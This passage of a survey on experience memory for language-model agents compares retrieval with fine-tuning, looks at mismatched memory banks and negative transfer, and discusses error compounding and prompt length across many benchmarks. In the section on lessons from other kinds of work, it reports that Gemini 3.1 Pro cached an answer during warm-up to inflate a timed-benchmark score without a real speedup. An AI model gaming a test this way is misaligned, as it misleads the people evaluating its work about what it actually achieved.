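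Gemma improved the most on ALFWorld, from solving two hard tasks to solving 45, but did not improve on the hard ScienceWorld tasks. Its success rate on the easy ScienceWorld tasks more than doubled, from 15.3% with retrieval only at test time to 31.8% when it was also trained with retrieval. It evidently learned to use records in ScienceWorld, but only for familiar kinds of task. In a separate test, training with retrieval similarly raised Llama 3.1-8B's success rate on hard ALFWorld tasks from 44.3% to 80.3% but left it at 21.9% on ScienceWorld.

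Training with retrieval did not much reduce performance on familiar tasks. Ministral completed 97.3% of the easy ALFWorld tasks after training with retrieval and 98.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of one task. On easy ScienceWorld tasks, it scored 58.8% with retrieval in training and 38.8% without it.

The model was not trained on the hard tasks, but the retrieval bank held 1,805 expert attempts at the same types of ALFWorld task. The model fine-tuned without retrieval had no access to these attempts, so its low scores partly reflect missing data. The standard Qwen reached 94.1% on ALFWorld without retrieval when its training set included all six task types. It completed about 87% of the same 134 tasks when it was trained on easy tasks with retrieval and given the hard records at test time. Someone who already has the hard episodes may therefore do better to train on them directly.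 Combining fine-tuning with retrieval is more useful when new kinds of task keep arriving and retraining for each one is impractical.

Running the agent on tasks is a better way to decide when to stop training, and which version to keep, than comparing validation losses. Ferraz and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-8B's loss on validation episodes reached its minimum within the first few passes through the data and then rose, while its success often kept improving for much longer. One likely reason is that the expert's choices are partly arbitrary. An agent that confidently searches a different cabinet first gets a high loss but may still find the mug.

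### Sparse, mismatched and empty banks

Ferraz and colleagues also changed the bank while keeping the fine-tuned Ministral models fixed. These figures are averages over three runs on the hard tasks, so those for the full bank differ slightly from the main results.

| Bank | ALFWorld, retrieval only at test | ALFWorld, retrieval in training too | ScienceWorld, retrieval only at test | ScienceWorld, retrieval in training too |
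|---|---|---|---|---|
| All expert records of hard tasks | 68.3% | 91.8% | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| Five expert records per hard task type | 50.8% | 83.6% | 22.9% | 54.7% |
| Stronger model's records of hard tasks | 65.6% | 90.2% | 33.9% | 38.0% |
| Expert records of easy tasks only | 29.5% | 41.5% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Empty | 31.1% | 30.6% | 14.6% | 3.1% |
| Own first attempts | 31.1% | 60.7% | 6.2% | 4.7% |
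| Own first attempts and all expert records | 67.2% | 93.4% | 21.9% | 29.7% |

The model trained with retrieval performs nearly as well with five records of each type as with the full bank. On ALFWorld, cutting the bank from 1,805 records to 15 lowers its score by eight points, while the model trained without retrieval loses more than twice as much. The small ALFWorld bank has an advantage, though, because the agent sees fewer failures. The expert succeeded in 13 of its 15 episodes but in only 62% of those in the full bank.

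The records' relevance matters more than their number. With nearly 1,750 records of easy tasks, the trained model completes fewer than half as many hard ALFWorld tasks as it does with 15 records of the right types.

On ScienceWorld, all six models that Ferraz and colleagues tested with an empty bank did worse if they had trained with retrieval. Ministral's success rate, for example, was 3.1%, compared with 14.6% for the version trained without records. Training that always supplies good examples does little to teach a model to manage without them. ALFWorld showed no such pattern.

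Mixing some empty or irrelevant memory blocks into training might reduce this dependence. *SimCRAFT* (2026) similarly adds irrelevant context and altered parameters when training agents to plan remote-sensing workflows, but its agents retrieve standard procedures rather than past episodes.

### Using failed attempts

Ministral's own first attempts at ALFWorld's hard tasks all failed, but retrieving them raised the success rate of the model trained with retrieval from 30.6% to 60.7%. The model fine-tuned without retrieval did not improve when it was given the same attempts.

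The failed attempts must have come from Ministral before fine-tuning rather than from the trained model, because the fine-tuned models complete about 30% of these tasks with an empty bank and this set contains no successes. The second attempt also takes place in the same room as the first, so a failed record can show that the mug is on countertop 1 even if the agent then did the wrong thing with it. The trained model may therefore be using the failures more to locate objects than to learn from mistakes. It had little practice at learning from failures, since only 44 of the 1,748 easy ALFWorld records were unsuccessful. Retrieving only failures from other rooms would help distinguish these explanations.

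On ScienceWorld, adding failed attempts to the full expert bank cut the trained model's success from 47.9% to 29.7%, and adding them to the small expert bank cut it from 54.7% to 14.1%. Failed attempts alone made almost no difference. The search compares task descriptions, and an earlier attempt at the same task has an identical description, so a failed attempt probably took at least one of the two places in the prompt. Nearly half of the failed attempts had ended with the lowest possible score. Reserving one place for a successful record could prevent much of the damage, but this is untested.

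### Fine-tuning and retrieval from the same bank

In the experiments with easy and hard tasks, some episodes were available for retrieval but not for fine-tuning. Sarukkai and colleagues provide a more even comparison. For each benchmark, they used their best self-collected bank with GPT-4o-mini, once as a source of examples and once as training data. The fine-tuned agent's prompt contained no examples.

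| Use of the bank | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 93% | 82% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning | 96% | 79% | 74% |

Fine-tuning scored higher than retrieval on two of the three benchmarks, but the differences are small. On ALFWorld, the three-point difference is about four tasks, which is within the uncertainty of the retrieval figure. The test tasks were the same kinds of tasks as the training tasks, which suits fine-tuning. Retrieval may have done better on InterCode-SQL because a random split of the questions probably puts some questions about the same database in both the training and test sets. An old record can then contain the exact table names a new query needs.

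Retrieval also works with models that nobody outside the provider can fine-tune. Sarukkai and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned agent that also retrieves.

### A preregistered robot study

*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) compared keeping experience in a model's weights with keeping it in the prompt, using a simulated robot arm that had to reach within 5 cm of a cube. Gemma-4-31B, a model that accepts images, chose where the arm should move. After each episode it wrote a short lesson, which was stored with the camera image from the start of the episode rather than the full trajectory. At the start of a new episode, the model retrieved lessons from similar situations, along with their images.

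Tu trained four LoRA versions of the same model on this agent's episodes, using the same 992 good decisions and 1,799 bad ones for each. One version learned to write only the action. The other three learned to write the agent's reasoning, the gist of the retrieved lessons, or both before the action. Tu then ran each version on the same 100 starting positions, first without the bank and later with it attached and frozen.

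| What the model learned to write | Successes without the bank | Successes with the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 25 | 53 |
| Reasoning and action | 15 | 49 |
| Lesson and action | 19 | 55 |
| Lesson, reasoning and action | 26 | 53 |
| No fine-tuning | not run on these starts | 48 |

Tu preregistered the main hypotheses and tests before any training. The first hypothesis was that a model trained to write lessons and reasoning would beat one trained on actions alone, but they scored 26 and 25. This is weak evidence that the lessons failed to enter the weights, because the test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the ten-point difference it was designed to find. In the second preregistered comparison, the agent with the bank scored 49 and the one without it scored 26 ($p = 0.0008$), but the two agents also have different weights. With the same weights, the bank raised successes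 from 15 to 49. That comparison was not preregistered, but in runs that Tu registered afterwards, the other three versions gained 27 to 36 points from the bank.

In 29 of the 100 episodes, the agent with the bank succeeded and all four versions without it failed. About 19 such episodes would be expected by chance if the five agents' outcomes were independent. These 29 episodes didn't start farther from the cube than the others. The agent with the bank solved 44 episodes that the same weights had failed without it, but it must also have failed ten that they had solved.

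The arm's first move suggests why retrieval helped. Without the bank, all four versions shifted their first target sideways by an average of 7 to 8 cm, close to the average for the agent they had learned from, and the shift varied fairly little between episodes. With the bank attached, the size of the shift correlated with what each starting position required, at 0.29 to 0.49 in the later runs. Tu concludes that training transferred the average correction but not the correction for each situation. More data or a larger set of added weights might transfer both, since the model sees the starting position.

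Tu also cites a study by Wu, Ding and Huang of agents that operate graphical interfaces. In that study, procedures and facts about the current state worked better in the prompt, but lessons worked better in the weights. The two results could be consistent if those lessons were general rules, which suit the weights because they always apply, whereas advice about one starting position is useful only when that position comes up.

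With the bank attached, the original model scored 48, so fine-tuning added no detectable benefit. The standard Qwen showed a similar pattern on hard ALFWorld tasks. With retrieval, it completed 70.5% both before and after ordinary fine-tuning, and reached 90.2% only after training with records in its prompt. Tu did not train a version with retrieved lessons in its prompt, so it is unknown whether that would have raised success above 55 in the robot study.

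On a second, harder reaching task, the bank raised successes only from 14 to 20 out of 100, a difference that could be chance. That bank held 100 lessons, compared with 547 for the first task, and few came from episodes in which the arm reached its target. The episodes that succeeded only with the bank began an average of 14 cm from the target, while those that failed both with and without it began about 22 cm away. The agent retrieved lessons only before its first move, so they could correct its initial direction but gave it no new guidance along the way.

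## When retrieved examples mislead, and what they cannot teach

Even an accurate record of a successful episode can make an agent fail a task that it would otherwise complete, which is called negative transfer. One failure isn't enough to show it, because agents succeed on some runs and fail on others by chance, so it helps to count changes in both directions. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* reports these counts for GPT-5.4-mini on 134 ALFWorld tasks. With raw trajectories in its prompt, the agent failed 38 tasks that it had completed without them and completed 13 that it had failed without them. Chance is very unlikely to produce so large a gap. The trajectories contained outdated commands, which also cut the smaller Qwen model's success rate to 20.1%.

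### The right steps for the opposite goal

*STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared memory systems on 23 ScienceWorld tasks, including some in which the agent has to find a living thing. An agent without memory solved these living-thing tasks. Hermes, an open-source agent framework with its own memory, scored −100 on them with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −80 with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. ScienceWorld gives −100 for a mistake that ends the task, such as committing to the wrong object.

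Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that the search returned a concrete procedure for a similar-looking but opposite goal, and the agent followed it exactly. If the task were to find a living thing, for example, a procedure for finding a non-living thing would have the agent look through the same rooms using commands that all worked, but pick out the wrong object and put it in a box.

Embedding search is prone to this because opposite tasks share most of their words. "Heat tin until it melts" and "cool tin until it solidifies" involve the same material and much the same equipment. STRATA, the memory system that Zhu and colleagues propose, therefore gives each record tags for its operation and its object, and scores a record by

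$$s = 0.40\,c + 0.25\,g + 0.30\,J + 0.05\,w.$$

Here $c$ is the similarity between the task and the record's content, $g$ is its similarity to the record's stated goal and conditions of use, and $w$ is the overlap in words. $J$ is the number of tags that the task and the record share, divided by the number that appear in either. A heating task and a cooling record that both concern tin share one tag out of three, so $J$ is 1/3 and the record scores 0.20 less than it would with identical tags. That should put it below a heating record if the bank has one, but otherwise the cooling record can still come first. STRATA ignores records that score below 0.35, but the cooling record's wording is so similar to the task's that it would easily pass.

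Contrast links deal with this remaining case. A rule links any two records with opposite operations. When the search returns one of them, the program also fetches the other and adds a warning not to confuse them. The table gives scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Memory | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 84.0 | 34.4 |
| STRATA without tags | 80.3 | 89.1 | 35.7 |
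| STRATA without contrast links | 78.7 | 89.5 | 43.8 |
| STRATA with links placed by hand | 89.8 | 95.4 | 44.9 |
| STRATA with links placed by rule | 96.7 | 98.6 | 45.6 |

On ScienceWorld, STRATA outperformed an empty memory only when it had both the tags and the links. The links made little difference on WebArena, where few tasks are opposites of one another, and this pattern supports the explanation. The size of the ScienceWorld gain is less certain. With 23 tasks, one task going from −100 to 100 raises the average by 8.7 points, so two such changes could account for nearly all of the 18-point gain.

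The links also haven't fixed the case that prompted them. Zhu and colleagues gave the rule two pairs of opposites, heat/cool and create/delete. Neither pair covers the search for living things, and the experiment added links to STRATA's memory, not to Hermes. Simple retrieval doesn't always fail this badly, either. A plain list of episode summaries, searched by embedding, scored 84.8 on the same tasks without any links.

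### Lessons from other kinds of work

Opposite goals are one kind of mismatch. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied mismatches more broadly, using six coding benchmarks that range from short programming puzzles to machine-learning research. While the agent worked on one benchmark, its memory bank held only records from the others. The agent used GPT-5-mini, saw three records at a time and had three attempts at each task.

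The agent solved about 257 of 491 tasks without memory, 262 with raw trajectories and 275 with "insights", which are short advice without file names and similar details. These counts are inferred from the published percentages and the benchmark sizes that fit them. Foreign experience helped a little overall, and trajectories helped least. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, trajectories lowered the success rate from 31.5% to 27.0%.

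Kim and colleagues examined the tasks that the agent solved only without memory and identified three causes of failure with memory. Some records looked relevant but came from a problem with a different structure, and the agent adopted their assumptions. Records about testing could create false confidence, with the agent writing superficial checks, treating a pass as proof, and missing part of the specification. The agent also followed sound habits from earlier tasks where they broke the new task's rules. In one case, it tried to use a file-writing routine from R, a statistics language, in a C++ program. Even with three attempts per task, some of the failures must be due to chance, so the categories are more useful as a list of mistakes to look for than as a measure of how often memory causes them.

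Stronger models make similar mistakes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, had seven frontier models write lessons from a finished AI research task and apply them to other tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 spent six rounds applying caching, which saves results for reuse, to a text-comparison task whose inputs hardly ever repeated. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote down a lesson it called "semantic mocking". On a later task to speed up a cryptographic calculation, it computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored answer during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 although the calculation was no faster, so a program that keeps whatever scored well would store this episode as a success.

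### Detailed and abstract experience

Two studies give only limited support for filling banks with general advice instead of detailed trajectories. Kim and colleagues compared the most task-specific insights with the most general ones within a single format, and the general ones did better by only 1.1 points on average. In Li and colleagues' study, all three models tested did better with extracted lessons than with access to the complete files of the earlier task, but those files contained far more than a trajectory.

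Details matter more when the old and new tasks are of the same kind. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* includes a test on TravelPlanner, where an agent must plan a trip that meets a budget and many other constraints. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.3% of plans passed without retrieved memory, 6.4% with records condensed into lists of constraints, and 11.3% with full trajectories. The condensed records evidently left out something useful about how the parts of a plan fit together.

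Rewriting records for the new task, which worked well in *Beyond Retrieval*, also depends on how closely the record matches that task. Kim and colleagues had a model rewrite the retrieved insights before giving them to the agent. Across three benchmarks, the agent solved about 181 of 290 tasks with the rewritten insights, compared with 187 with the unedited insights and 174 without memory. When the record comes from another kind of work, the rewriter has little to adapt and may specialise advice that was more useful in its general form.

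### The order of past experience

As a memory bank grows, it can lose a benefit it once provided. In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this by repeatedly testing an agent on the same task, the probe, while it gained experience on other tasks. To determine first which tasks would help with the probe, they showed three models one task as an example before another, recorded whether success went up or down, and used the majority result to label each pair as helpful, neutral or harmful.

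Each sequence starts with the probe, then five helpful tasks, then the probe again. A hundred more tasks follow, with the probe repeated after every 6 to 12 of them. Of these hundred tasks, 70% are helpful in a mostly helpful history and 70% are harmful in a mostly harmful one. Attempts at the probe never enter the memory. All eight agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The next table shows how far success on the probe rose above its starting level, in percentage points, for two of the agents. The figures are calculated from the published transfer and forgetting scores for BigCodeBench, a set of single-turn coding tasks. Plain retrieval searches raw trajectories by embedding, while AutoSkill extracts reusable skills.

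| Agent and history | After five helpful tasks | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, mostly helpful | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| Plain retrieval, mostly harmful | 20.0 | 5.1 |
| AutoSkill, mostly helpful | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| AutoSkill, mostly harmful | 7.2 | 6.7 |

Plain retrieval lost most of its early gain in both histories, even though the helpful records were still in the bank. Newer records must have looked more similar to the probe and replaced them in the prompt. The agent still stayed above its starting level on average, so the "harmful" experience only reduced the benefit of memory. The early gains differ so much between the two histories that the probe tasks were probably not equally difficult.

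In a shorter experiment, agents faced five tasks before the second probe and five more before the third. When the harmful tasks came first and the helpful ones second, seven of the eight agents recovered at the third probe. When the order was reversed, five agents lost part of what they had gained. Yang and colleagues conclude that recent experience counts most. But the bank held at most ten records by then, half of them from the latest block, so the result may reflect the small bank's composition more than recency.

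The order in which raw trajectories enter a memory bank shouldn't matter once the bank is frozen, because retrieval searches the same records either way. Order can matter if a model distils the records as they arrive. In *LifeMem*, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.1% when similar tasks arrived together and 39.6% when the same tasks arrived in random order. The trajectories were identical, so the difference must come from how the system grouped them and what skills it extracted from each group.

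Checking retrieved records just before use can limit the damage. Yang and colleagues added a step in which a model passes each record on unchanged, reduces it to general guidance or discards it. With this step, all three agents they tested lost less of their early gain, by up to 16.8 points. AutoSkill's average success on the coding tasks still fell by two to three points, which suggests that the step also removed useful material.

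### When memory makes no clear difference

Memory had no consistent effect on success in *From Language to Action*, the study of a simulated household robot. In one task, putting three objects on a shelf, three of the four language models always succeeded, so memory could not raise their success. In the other, swapping a mug and a cube, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 improved slightly as they accumulated up to three records, while Qwen3 Coder got slightly worse.

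The paper suggests that wrong labels may be responsible. After each attempt, the agent wrote a report and decided whether it had succeeded. DeepSeek always reported success, so about a quarter of its swap records described failed swaps as successes. This is another case of errors propagating from wrong records, and the study therefore can't show whether correctly labelled records would have helped.

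### One slip in thirty steps

Accurate and relevant records still leave a problem, because a record of success mostly shows what to do when the attempt is going well. Suppose an agent with good examples chooses a wrong action 2% of the time, independently at each step. Its chance of completing 30 steps without a mistake is

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55.$$

With an error rate of 1%, the chance is 74%. To reach 90%, the agent would need an error rate of about 0.35%.

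A mistake does the most harm when it leads to a situation that the examples don't cover. Suppose an ALFWorld agent that needs a mug picks up a cup. It can carry only one object, so it has to put the cup down before it can take the mug. A record of heating a mug without mistakes doesn't include that step. The agent may then follow the recorded steps with the cup, heating it and putting it on the shelf, and each step makes the attempt less like any stored success.

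Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost an agent that imitates an expert. Let every one of $T$ steps have a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$. Let $\epsilon$ be the average probability that the agent's action differs from the expert's, measured only in the situations that the expert encounters. Then

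$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the expert's policy. The argument takes two steps. The probability that the agent has departed from the expert's course by any given step is at most the sum of its error probabilities so far, and so at most $T\epsilon$. After departing, it can pay at most 1 per step. Adding $T\epsilon$ over all $T$ steps gives $T^2\epsilon$, so a task twice as long can cost four times as much extra.

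For 30 steps and a 2% error rate, the bound is 18 out of a possible 30, which is a loose worst case. If errors occur independently and the agent never recovers, the expected extra cost is about 7.7. The bound is less severe for success rates, which count only the final outcome. The agent's failure rate can exceed the expert's by at most $T\epsilon$, or 60 percentage points here, which is close to the 45% chance of at least one error.

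Language-model agents often do recover, since they can recognize from a reply such as "Nothing happens" that something went wrong and use their general knowledge to find alternatives. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proved a better bound for this case. If the expert could repair any single mistake at an extra cost of at most $u$, and $\epsilon$ is the agent's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, the agent's total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the task length $T$. However, keeping $\epsilon$ small is hard, because the agent has to act well after its own mistakes as well as on the expert's route.

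This is a reason for a memory bank to include some episodes in which an agent went wrong and recovered. The agent's own successful runs contain such recoveries, whereas a scripted expert that seldom errs leaves few. By searching at every step, the agent could then find the relevant part of an earlier recovery when it needs it. Records of recovery don't help when a mistake is final, as in ScienceWorld's −100 cases.

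### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Examples can help a model recognize a task it already knows, or they can teach it something new. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated these two effects using classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. In one version, they assigned the labels at random, so the model could still see that the task was about the tone of reviews but could learn nothing from the pairings. In the other, they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols and kept the pairings correct, so the model had to learn from the examples what each symbol meant.

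With random labels, the models still performed better than chance, but larger models and more examples hardly helped. When the labels were arbitrary symbols, both improved performance. The models are old, so this difference matters more than the scores.

Most ALFWorld tasks mainly require recognition. Any recent language model already encodes the fact that a microwave heats things, and the record supplies the commands and the expected order of events. Kim and colleagues found something similar in coding. They had GPT-5 classify how insights had helped in tasks that the agent failed without memory and solved with it. Algorithmic strategies accounted for only 5.5% of the benefit. Most of the rest came from working habits, such as inspecting the files first, making small edits and testing them. Their memory bank excluded the benchmark under test, so the agent might have learned more from records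 of closely related problems.

Models can also learn arbitrary conventions from examples, sometimes too readily. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, the prompt always included a working example of an episode, but ten retrieved trajectories with old commands overrode it. The number-prediction task in Xiong and colleagues' revised study also requires learning, since the model can infer the hidden weights only from the examples.

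There is much less evidence that a few examples can teach a long procedure whose steps the model could not have worked out itself. When Ferraz and colleagues' agents saw only examples of easier tasks, they seldom completed the hard ones. Examples also do not teach a model how to use them. Even with the right examples in its prompt, Gemma 3-4B solved few hard ALFWorld tasks until it was fine-tuned with retrieved examples.

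A direct test would use an environment with invented rules, such as a microwave that cools objects. An agent that only recognises tasks would keep using the microwave to heat things, even if the records showed it cooling them. Varying the number of records and the length of the procedure would show how much the agent can learn from its prompt.

### Reading long prompts

Adding examples lengthens the prompt, which can hurt performance even when nothing in the prompt is misleading. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested models on mathematics, question answering and coding with varying amounts of extra text. Performance fell by 14% to 85% as the input grew, even when the extra text was blank space. The inputs were well within the models' stated limits, and the models could still reproduce the relevant passage. A model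 that can find the right information in a long prompt may therefore still fail to reason well with it.

The effect in agent tasks seems smaller at moderate lengths. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* allows several comparisons on ALFWorld.

| What the prompt contains | Average tokens of memory | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectories, old commands | 15,401 | 20.1% | 69.4% |
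| The same, cut to fit a limit | 2,004 | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Full trajectories, corrected commands | 15,342 | 82.1% | 88.1% |
| Corrected actions only | 290 | 79.1% | 91.8% |

Cutting the faulty trajectories raised the larger model's score by 11 points, though this also removed many of the faulty commands. Once the commands were correct, a bare list of actions did about as well as the full trajectories with one-fiftieth of the text. The two formats still differed by four or five tasks, but in opposite directions for the two models. On ALFWorld, the extra text in long trajectories is hardly worth including, even when it does no harm.

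Zhu and colleagues' results likewise don't show that less text is always better. Which records remained mattered more than how many lines the agent had to read. When STRATA never deleted anything, it put an average of 48.7 lines of memory in the prompt and scored 70.7 across the benchmarks. Ordinary deletion halved the text but lowered the score to 69.8. When the program protected records that connect different groups of tasks, the prompt contained almost the same amount of text as with ordinary deletion, but the score rose to 72.9.

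### Simple retrieval against elaborate systems

Even with these limits, plain retrieval does surprisingly well. In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) compared about ten memory systems on streams of tasks, with each agent's memory growing as it worked. Their simple method, ExpRAG, stores each attempt with its outcome and retrieves the most similar ones. The more elaborate ReMem also lets the agent review and reorganise its memory during a task. The table shows average success over four interactive environments, including ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

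| Agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and acting, without stored procedures | 32% | 57% |
| Best of the six existing memory systems | 31% | 50% |
| Most recent episodes | 39% | 58% |
| Most similar episodes (ExpRAG) | 46% | 63% |
| ReMem | 50% | 78% |

Only ReMem did better than ExpRAG on average. With Gemini, ReMem led by four points, so retrieval alone provided most of the gain. Several of the existing systems were designed for conversations or factual questions, which makes them weak baselines. Still, none of them beat the agent without stored procedures, and even showing the agent its latest episodes worked better than any of them.

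Retrieval helps on average, but it sometimes hurts performance. On PDDL, a set of formal planning problems, retrieval lowered Claude's success from 75% to 72%. The benefit also depends on how similar the tasks are. Wei and colleagues found that ReMem gained more on datasets whose tasks lie closer together in embedding space. The correlation between similarity and gain was 0.72 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude.

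Failed attempts in the memory could also sharply reduce the success of simple retrieval. With Gemini on ALFWorld, the success rate fell from 59% to 25%, about the same as without stored procedures. With Claude on ScienceWorld, it fell from 46% to 27%. Claude's ALFWorld success barely changed, so a strong model can sometimes tolerate failures in its memory. ReMem was more robust in most cases. A similarity search may be enough for someone who can reliably identify successes, but otherwise there is more reason to use a system that reviews its own records.

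### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

A stronger model fails fewer tasks, so memory has fewer failures to prevent. Comparing gains in percentage points can therefore be misleading. A fairer measure is the share of failures that memory removes,

$$r = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{1 - s_0},$$

where $s_0$ is the success rate without memory and $s_1$ the rate with it. In Wei and colleagues' ALFWorld test, simple retrieval raised Gemini's success from 24% to 59% and Claude's from 51% to 74%. The gain is 35 points for one and 23 for the other, but memory removed about 46% of the failures in both cases. Zhu and colleagues' plain list of summaries likewise removed about a quarter of the ALFWorld failures for both DeepSeek models.

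This doesn't hold everywhere. On ScienceWorld, retrieval removed 29% of Gemini's failures and only 4% of Claude's. On WebArena, the list of summaries removed 8% of the weaker DeepSeek model's failures and 4% of the stronger one's.

*LifeMem* offers a possible explanation. In its main comparison, memory raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 15 points and the stronger DeepSeek-V3.2's by seven, but the results for particular kinds of task are more informative. The next table shows average scores without memory and with retrieved trajectories.

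| Task | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household and science tasks | 10.6 → 40.0 | 39.0 → 52.9 | 28.1 → 52.7 |
| Data analysis | 73.5 → 68.8 | 37.5 → 63.8 | 37.5 → 67.5 |
| Web browsing | 14.7 → 39.5 | 48.1 → 34.3 | 32.0 → 27.7 |

The models' scores are much closer together with memory than without it. In both data analysis and web browsing, the model that did best without memory scored lower with it, while the models that had done badly at data analysis gained 26 to 30 points. On web browsing, all four memory methods in the study lowered DeepSeek's score by 14 to 15 points. The records seem to draw an agent towards the recorded approach, which helps if the agent's own approach is worse and hinders it if its own is better. If so, the gain depends on how good the records are compared with what the agent would do alone, and a bank of old records should become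 less useful as models improve.

Among more recent models, gains from memory don't consistently rise or fall with ability. In Li and colleagues' study, lessons from other tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093, GPT-5.5's by 0.063 and Claude Opus 4.7's by 0.001, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017. DeepSeek started with the lowest score and Opus with the highest, which fits the idea that gains shrink as models get stronger, but lessons helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Gemini even though the two were close in overall ability. Much of DeepSeek's gain may come from avoiding scores of zero, which it received in 13 of 57 runs without lessons and in none with them. In Kim and colleagues' study, the weakest of three models gained least. *REM* found the opposite pattern in bug fixing, where the two strongest of five models did worse with every form of memory, though most of these results came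 from single runs.

Stronger models may be harder to mislead. The outdated trajectories hurt the larger Qwen model's performance much less than the smaller one's. But GPT-5.4-mini lost 19 points with them, so recent models can still be misled.

All of these studies compare different models, using whatever records each experiment had. Testing whether gains shrink as models improve would require running several generations of one model family on the same tasks, once with a fixed bank and once with records that each generation collected itself. If only the fixed bank lost its value, replacing the old records would restore the benefit. If both lost value, the stronger models would have little left to learn from past episodes on those tasks. The test should also include tasks that depend on private or local facts, such as where a company keeps its expense files, because a more capable model still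 has to find those facts.
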